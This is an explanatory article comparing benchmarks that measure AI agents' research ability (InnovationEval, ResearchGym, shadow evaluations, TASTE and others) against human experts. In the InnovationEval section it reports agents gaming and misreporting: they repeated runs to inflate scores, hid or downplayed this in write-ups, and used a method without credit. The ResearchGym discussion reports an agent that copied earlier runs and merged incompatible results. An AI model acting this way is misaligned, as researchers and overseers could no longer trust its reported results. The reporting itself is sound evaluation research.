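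Comparing one model run with one human run puts the models at a disadvantage, because their runs cost much less. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, mostly for the expert's time at $119 an hour. For the price of one human run, a company could start 32 runs of Opus 5.5 and keep the one with the best validation score. How much this would help is uncertain, because repeated runs may find the same ideas. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier rose from 0.58 on its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 on its highest. Making it think even more between experiments cost 53% more and raised its efficiency by an estimated 38%, although the interval for that estimate includes no gain.

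These costs also show how far TasteVal is from the work it is meant to represent. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100, all the GPU time in a run costs $100, so a compute multiplier of 2 saves $50. Compute efficiency matters far more at a leading AI company, where a single experiment may occupy thousands of GPUs. But using the multiplier to forecast progress at such companies assumes that skill at designing small experiments, run one at a time, carries over to large ones run in parallel, and TasteVal does not test that assumption.

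Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, which makes it easy to try many small changes and keep whatever works. Jaffe and Sherburn rate their tasks at 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, below Kwa and colleagues' estimate for writing a good research paper. They also say the features their tasks lack are among the most important in real frontier research. Models tend to do best where success is easy to check, so their lead would probably shrink on messier work, as the results with the hidden metric suggest.

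TasteVal's largest omission is the choice of problem. Every Researcher receives a question that somebody has already judged worth answering and that an expert can make progress on within 40 GPU hours. Outside such a test, researchers can spend months on a question that turns out to be uninteresting or impossible, and experience may help them avoid this. Because TasteVal doesn't test the ability to choose problems, a model could match the experts on it and still be a poor choice to direct a research programme. The short, well-defined problems may also help explain why models could beat the experts on TasteVal but fall far short of a published result in InnovationEval.

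## Comparing AI systems with the authors of a recent paper

InnovationEval's human reference is a team of authors who had already solved the problem. As in ResearchGym, the AI system gets the question but not the authors' answer, and the designers compare its result with theirs. This gives the designers an expert standard without paying to recruit anyone. The authors may have spent months on the question, and hiring one researcher for three months at $100 an hour would cost about $52,000.

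### Why a published result is hard to match

Because researchers mostly publish their successes, a published result can be a very high standard. Suppose 20 equally able teams try to improve a training method, and only the team with the best result publishes. Another team of the same ability would beat that result one time in 21. An AI system as good as these teams would therefore fall short about 95% of the time, and a reader who knew only the published paper might conclude that the system was far below human level.

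Selection also happens within a project. The authors may have dropped a dozen ideas before the one in the paper, and papers rarely describe those ideas or report the total weeks and GPU-hours spent on them. So if an agent's first five ideas fail, nobody can tell whether the authors' first five failed too.

Authors also have some choice over the question their paper addresses. A team whose method works well on three kinds of data and badly on a fourth can write a paper about only the first three. An agent given that question is then compared with the authors on data that suits their method.

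### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a paper it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results for one target, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO is a post-training method, which means it is used after the model's initial training on large amounts of text.

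Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the budget of a TasteVal run. Their task was to develop a new post-training technique that scored better than a strong existing method. They had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

The results are shares of the improvement that SDPO made:

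share of gain = (agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. With invented scores of 60 for the existing method and 70 for SDPO, that would mean reaching 63.5. But the model's technique made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of SDPO that the task allowed, the share fell to 15%. Even this may overstate how inventive the model was, because the gain seems to come from copying older methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

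Both models also inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. If a technique had no effect, and the scores of identical runs had a standard deviation of a fifth of SDPO's gain, the best of ten runs would still appear, on average, to achieve about 31% of that gain.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking, but can't tell how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Both write-ups also described the new techniques in detail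 but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

Human researchers sometimes report their luckiest run too, so a fair comparison would apply the same checks to the SDPO result. Still, a company that has to audit every result its agents produce saves much less of its researchers' time.

While Epoch AI was preparing the results, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, so these models only had to make the technique work, not discover it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not credit the method, although it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. Fable 5 received the text of the paper in a separate test, but neither it nor the newer models matched the paper's score.

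### What a single target paper can show

A model that matched SDPO fairly, without having seen it, would have shown that it can make at least one discovery of publishable quality. Failure would be weaker evidence, because many human teams would fail too. If one team in ten would match SDPO from the same starting point and budget, two AI systems with the same chance of success would both fail 81% of the time. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, since no human teams have attempted the task under these conditions.

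Fable 5 fell short of SDPO even when given the paper, which is more informative than the fact that the models failed. A team that falls short because it never had the right idea should do much better once it reads the paper, so bad luck in the search for ideas cannot explain Fable 5's result.

One paper also cannot show whether models would do better or worse in other areas of machine learning, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with more papers. It will need new papers anyway because the strongest models have probably trained on the SDPO paper. A later paper may be easier or harder, so a higher score next year would not necessarily mean that models had improved. Designers can separate model improvement from a change in difficulty by also running this year's models on next year's paper, which those models cannot have seen.

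### ResearchGym

ResearchGym uses five target papers, with three runs on each in its main experiment. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out for recognition in 2025, so the human standard is more selective than publication alone. They used a language model to extract details such as whether the code was public and how much GPU memory the experiments needed, then filtered on these details, which left 90 papers. They chose the final five by hand, looking for objective scoring, short experiments and room for new algorithms.

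They deleted the authors' method from each paper's code but kept the data, the scoring scripts and the earlier methods that the authors had tried to improve on. They also put the deleted method back to check that it produced roughly the published scores, because a published score can be partly due to a lucky run.

An agent using GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of API credit per run. It was given the scores to beat and could run the scoring script at any time. It beat the strongest earlier method in one of 15 runs and completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, which mostly test the same method on different data or in different settings. Giving the best run on each paper another 12 hours and $10 did not help.

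Selection among human teams cannot explain most of these failures. The earlier methods were already in the agent's files, so running the best one would have produced a tie. In the other 14 runs, the agent's own method did worse or had no valid score on the main sub-task.

The choice of scale can hide this. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the authors' score. On a paper about teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, the agent's best run reached an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 86.8% for the best earlier method and 88.0% for the authors' method. The agent finished 6.3 points below the method it started with, while the authors had improved accuracy by about 1.3 points. Yet the agent still achieved 91% of the authors' score. On InnovationEval's scale, its share of the gain would be about −500%.

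The one run that surpassed a published solution needs similarly careful interpretation. That solution came from a paper on explaining which points in a time series lead a model to its prediction. The paper scored explanations in two ways.

| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Best earlier method | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Authors' method | 0.463 | 0.602 |

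The reported 11.5% improvement over the earlier method is the average of a 31% gain on the first measure and an 8% loss on the second. Compared with the authors' method, the agent did 27% better on the first measure and 13% worse on the second, an average gain of 7%. Whether it beat the authors therefore depends on how much each measure matters. The agent found a new method that differed from the authors' and could complement it. Its other two runs on the same paper averaged only about 42% of the authors' score, so a single run would probably have missed this result.

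GPT-5 is now several generations old, and the other models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, are also from 2025. So the rate of one in 15 is a poor guide to current models.

### Shadow evaluations

InnovationEval and ResearchGym both need a score that agents can try to raise, which many research questions lack. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a paper's own authors as the standard of comparison. It is the Princeton-centred team's full account of two case studies, which the team calls shadow evaluations. In each, researchers with an unpublished paper reviewed an agent's attempt at the paper's central question as they would a conference submission.

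The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The "Personas" paper asks whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The "TabPFN" paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. It seeks a way to detect when such a model has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

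The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each agent had $3,000 of API credit, additional GPU credit, full web access and five days, which the team extended to six. The team also fixed a software bug during the runs and asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were unreadable.

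On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas authors gave their agent's paper a 2 and the TabPFN authors gave theirs a 1, both of which mean rejection. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The Personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait partly by counting typical words. Its reviewer objected that this could make the control over the trait look stronger than it was.

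The reviews also include information that a published score does not. The TabPFN reviewer wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried do not work. Both reviewers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents may therefore have started much as the authors did and fallen behind later.

Going by the logs, this seems to have happened when the agents were choosing an approach. The Personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three approaches, but settled on one after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. Neither agent started again, although both had plenty of time and API credit left. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of that credit, going by figures in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research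 assignment*.

The agents also had an AI reviewer that could see only their finished draft. It accepted none of their drafts in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections the authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims. They also lost track of their instructions. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

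Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This agent used a real dataset whose data had changed over time or between places, but it also ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

The team found no significant reward hacking in any of these runs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result, yet in InnovationEval it used repeated runs to inflate its score. The difference may be that InnovationEval set a fixed score to beat. ResearchGym also set a score to beat, and an agent in Claude Code copied files from earlier runs during its experiments. In another run, the agent presented the best results of two incompatible set-ups as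 one method. However, a few runs under different conditions cannot establish the cause.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors for the probability that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The median answer was 30%. If that were the true rate, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections are little evidence against that estimate. The low scores are stronger evidence, because neither paper came close to acceptance. The team replies that the same failures appeared in all five runs, including two pilots, and plans to test more papers with newer models.

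The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. One comment suggests that this may have affected their reviews. In a side note that he said he would leave out of a real review, the Personas reviewer wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could miss that point and still do good research. The reviewers also co-authored the evaluation.

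Kirgis and colleagues accept that the reviews were not blind but argue that the agents' papers were unambiguously poor. They have published the reviews and invite other experts to judge the agents' work. The AI reviewer's objections also support them to some extent, since it had no rival paper to defend. However, it saw only papers that deserved rejection, so the team can't tell whether it can distinguish good papers from bad ones or rejects everything. A stronger check would give other researchers the same question and six days, then have independent experts review all the papers without knowing who wrote them. This would also provide the missing human baseline, which is needed because NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too.

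The original authors had much more time than the agents and used far more GPU-hours. The team replies that the agents left resources unused, were given only one question from each paper, and were criticized for the quality of their experiments rather than the number. This reply is convincing for Claude Opus 4.8 but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of API credit.

The agents also had to submit a paper, whereas a human team that finds nothing can abandon the project. The comparison therefore leaves out the projects that people abandoned, and blinding the reviewers would not fix this. The team that ran the agents acknowledges that having to submit a paper may have pushed the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result.

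Other objections concern the software and the team. A reader of the AI as Normal Technology essay on the study points out that planning, budgeting and deciding when to stop depend on the scaffold as well as the model. A conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models also forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each erased some of the agent's working context. The team thinks this mattered little, because both runs failed in similar ways and the run in Codex reproduced most of the failures. Some of the team's leading members are also known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help. AI as Normal Technology says the team wants people who disagree with its members to join future evaluations.

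### Ideas and execution

The three tests seem to point to different obstacles for agents. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the necessary engineering but lacked judgement and creativity. Results from the other two tests suggest that agents also have serious trouble carrying out ideas. In InnovationEval, models fell short even when they had the method. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave some agents a short description of the original authors' main idea and still saw poor results. In one case, the agent interpreted the idea correctly, but the part of its program meant to generate training data never produced any. The agent scored 71, compared with the original authors' 4,102.

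Some of the disagreement may come from GPT-5's age, but Fable 5.1 is newer than Claude Opus 4.8 and also failed to make SDPO work. The word "execution" also covers both writing code that runs and making a good idea work, and an agent can do the first without the second. When the first version of a method gives poor results, a researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong or the implementation is flawed. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, an idea known to work, after a few bad experiments, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on their early hypotheses. The apparent execution problem in InnovationEval may therefore partly be poor judgement about negative results.

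### How the three designs differ

| | InnovationEval | ResearchGym | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent was told | The kind of technique to develop and the existing method to beat | The goal, the earlier methods' code and the scores to beat | The question and its background, with no fixed score to beat |
| Who judged the result | Epoch AI's researchers, using scores and transcripts | The original papers' scoring scripts | The original authors, as conference reviewers |
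| Human standard | SDPO's published gain | The best earlier method and the authors' score | The authors' view of what a top conference should accept |
| How human effort counted | Only the published result counted | Only the published scores counted | The authors advised on budgets, but their own effort did not affect the score |

An agent that is told more has less of the research to do. ResearchGym gave its agent a measure of success and a program to calculate it, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what evidence would answer the question. Automatic scoring makes ResearchGym easy to repeat with new models, but it misses useful findings that don't raise the score. The original authors can recognise such findings, and they noted a few minor results of interest in the papers they rejected.

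None of the three tests measures how much work the human result took, so none can show whether an agent is cheaper or faster than the authors. The agents had a tenth as many GPU-hours as SDPO's authors if the authors used 30,000, including those spent on failed ideas, but three times as many if the authors used 1,000. Authors could help by publishing roughly how long they worked, how much computing they used and how many ideas they tried.

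Designers could reduce the selection problem further by enlisting research groups at the start of their projects, before anyone knows which will succeed. Each group would record its hours, computing and abandoned ideas. If four of ten groups produced a publishable result, an agent that did the same on four of the ten questions would match the groups' success rate, although only four human papers would appear. The research might take a year, but the designers could run the agents at the end, using the best models available then, provided that none of the results had become public.

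## Scoring research by expert judgement

Kirgis and colleagues asked the original authors to judge the agents' papers because no program could score them. If equally qualified experts often disagree about the same work, an AI system's score depends partly on which expert the designers happened to ask.

### How often expert committees disagree

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested the consistency of their peer review by sending a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed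 on 35%.

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed even less on which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. This disagreement affects any benchmark that uses acceptance at a top conference as its human standard. If an AI system wrote two papers, each as good as a typical accepted paper, NeurIPS would reject both about a quarter of the time.

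The two committees' average scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59, which also estimates the reliability of one committee's average score. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising that reliability to 0.8 would take nearly three times as many reviewers per paper. Cortes and Lawrence adjusted the 2014 scores for harsh and lenient reviewers and attributed about half of the remaining variation to opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

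### How TASTE's designers raised agreement

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test how well models choose between AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts that described a research need. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each prompt, they rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

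Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

The recorded discussions help explain this. In 17% of 129 disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. An hour's discussion may not settle the 23% in which the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% in which they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

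For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs in total. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with the correct answer 77% of the time. This figure avoids the main flaw in GPQA's expert baseline because Baig and colleagues, unlike GPQA's designers, did not use the comparison group's answers to select the items. It is still imprecise, since dropping different pairs to meet the ten-pair limit could have moved it to anywhere between 70% and 82%.

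After filtering, TASTE tests only whether a model can pick the proposal that one researcher confidently considered much better. It leaves out close calls, which may be most of what a research group faces when choosing its next project. The excluded pairs had no dependable answer to score a model against, because researchers agreed about them no more often than chance.

### The highest score that disagreement allows

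Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that each expert finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

TASTE's 77% agreement implies that q is about 0.87, so a model that always knew the correct answer would match about 87% of the labels. The other 13% would be labellers' mistakes, and a model could score above 87% only by predicting those mistakes. This ceiling is about ten points above the typical researcher's 77%. For the unfiltered judgements, agreement is 53% and q is about 0.62, so a model that always knew the correct answer would score only about 62%.

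These ceilings are rough because experts differ in skill, and because shared misconceptions can make them agree more without making their judgements more accurate. Designers can raise the ceiling by using the majority view of several experts as the label. With three experts per pair, the ceiling would rise from 87% to about 95% on TASTE's pairs, but only from 62% to 68% on the unfiltered ones.

Low agreement can also make unequal proposals look equal. In a side study, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare Opus 4.6's proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues attribute the even split mostly to noise. If a researcher picks the better proposal 62% of the time (q = 0.62), human proposals that were better in 90% of pairs would win only about 60% of the comparisons.

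### Models' scores on TASTE

Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%, so any score in that range is consistent with guessing. The true range is wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

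Fable 5 is at the edge of this band, and it was the highest scorer of many models. If 19 models guessed independently, their highest score would average about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. But TASTE is too small to rank the models.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to attribute to chance, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models worked alone. Among pairs of proposals from different prompts that passed the confidence and score filters, researchers agreed 79% of the time after discussion and 59% before it. Four proposals also appear in a large share of the benchmark's pairs. On the 52 pairs without them, researchers agreed about 70% of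 the time and Fable 5 scored 62%, a gap well within the margin of error.

Models did particularly badly when both proposals answered the same prompt. With the prompt visible, Fable 5 scored 31% on these pairs and 69% on pairs from different prompts. Its explanations often focused on how well a proposal answered the prompt, although the instructions said to judge the proposal itself. Hiding the prompt raised the average score of five models on same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points. There are only 18 same-prompt pairs, but some of the models' apparent weakness in judgement may come from how they read the instructions.

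### Agreeing with experts and being right

A model could agree with experts and still be wrong about which research is worth doing. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting the references. A model with better judgement than TASTE's researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so that person's blind spots strongly affect the scores.

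Baig and colleagues reply that human judgement is the only standard available for research that nobody can verify, such as forecasts of the risks from future AI systems. This is why they looked for cases where people agree. They also argue that a model that predicts experts' judgements well would be useful because it could substitute for researchers' feedback on proposals.

This is a good answer for an organisation that wants faster feedback of the kind its staff already give, but it is less convincing as a defence of TASTE as a measure of research judgement. In the main test, each model had to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals, which is a different task from forming its own opinion of them. When the models were asked for their own opinions instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. The rise could be noise.

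### Citations as a measure of quality

Designers can avoid relying on a panel's opinion by asking models to predict what happened to real papers. *TastyBench* (December 2025) ranked 38 papers by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. The papers were from early 2024 and were about using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve language models' reasoning. Models read short descriptions of two papers at a time, without results, and chose the more promising project. *TastyBench* combined these choices into a ranking and measured its correlation with the citation ranking.

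They chose citation speed because it needs no experts and gives some indication of how much a paper helped other researchers. Citation speed favours methods that many people can quickly use in their own work, which are also the most likely to speed up AI research. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted citation speed poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but these sections often discuss the results.

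However, citations depend on more than the quality of the idea. A team with more computing power can run more convincing experiments, and famous authors attract readers. The designers name both problems and suspect the measure is flawed. They also required each paper to have at least 20 citations, which left out most failures, so the test doesn't show whether a model can recognise an idea that won't work.

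*TastyBench* has no human baseline, and experts might do as badly as the models. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores for 414 accepted papers and the papers' citations over the next seven years. For rejected papers, the correlation was 0.22. Reviewers therefore seem better at spotting weak papers than at telling good papers from excellent ones, though the difference may be partly because accepted papers have similar scores. *TastyBench* also covers mainly successful papers, so low scores do not show that models are worse than people. *TastyBench* concludes only that the models tested were not superhuman.

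### Whether seniority improves judgement

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object that citations build up over years and depend on where a paper appears and whom its authors know, so they use the standing of the journal that published the work instead. They turned 120 recent management articles, 30 from each of four tiers of journal, into short pitches containing only the research question and theory. People and models had to identify each pitch's journal tier.

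The study is unusual because it compares senior and junior judges on the same task. The senior judges were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and the junior judges were 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

| Judge | Pitches placed in the correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
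| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Eleven leading models of March 2026, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven | 38.8% |
| Best model trained on journal outcomes | 59.2% |

Seniority made little difference. The senior group led by 4.5 points, but the margin of error would be about 5 points either way if the ratings were independent. The two groups' majority votes were almost equally accurate, even though the junior group had about 21 ratings per pitch and the senior group about three. When Gong and colleagues cut the junior panels to the same size, their votes were still about as accurate. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy either. Senior judges may still have a small advantage, particularly because Gong and colleagues removed junior researchers who rushed and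 seem not to have screened the senior group similarly.

This suggests that designers may get better value from a larger panel of junior researchers than from a few eminent ones. But the evidence comes from management research, and experience might help machine-learning experts more. Someone who has run hundreds of experiments may know which methods usually fail, but these pitches did not include methods.

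The low scores also reflect how the study asked the question. The experts agreed on a pitch's tier hardly more often than chance, but they agreed moderately well on which pitches were better. They seem to have ranked the pitches similarly but drawn the lines between tiers in different places. Models show a similar pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 38.8% of the tiers right, but it picked the better of two pitches 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No people took the two-pitch version, so it can't show whether people or models are better at comparing ideas.

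The best of the trained models, the small Qwen3-4B, learned from 4,479 other pitches labelled with their journal tiers. It clearly beat both human groups at this task. But it may have learned which topics and theories leading journals prefer, and a journal's decision also depends on methods and results that the pitch leaves out. Gong and colleagues describe the tier as a proxy for true quality.

### Ideas before and after researchers carry them out

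Experts can also judge an idea, then judge the result after someone carries it out. The best-known example began with a 2024 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, in which researchers rated ideas about language technology without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated its ideas as significantly more novel than those written by human experts.

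The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers. Each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
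|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more and ended up lower on all four. However, with only 43 projects, the final difference is not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the human ideas were better.

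Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ones, so poorer execution could explain some of the fall. It probably isn't the main cause, because reviewers gave both groups of projects almost equal marks for code quality and for following the original idea. Reviewers of the finished papers also had more to criticise, such as missing comparisons and weak results, but this was true of both groups.

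For individual ideas, scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those that most excited reviewers beforehand even tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. This is a serious problem for any benchmark in which experts rate only proposals. TASTE may be affected, because its researchers tended to prefer proposals that models rated as more novel and harder to complete. If novel proposals often lead to disappointing results, a model that gave novelty less weight could make better choices and still score worse on TASTE.

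The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The finding about reviewers should stay relevant longer, because it concerns how well people can judge an idea before anyone has tried it.

Few groups have repeated this design, probably because of the cost. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the researchers and reviewers cost over $120,000, not counting computing. Some later work avoids ratings. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall mix of ideas from language models with the mix in published papers, although a model could match that mix with mediocre ideas.

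*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists predicting an idea's outcome as an open problem. Designers could score such predictions against experimental results instead of opinions, and could use experts' predictions on the same ideas as a human baseline.
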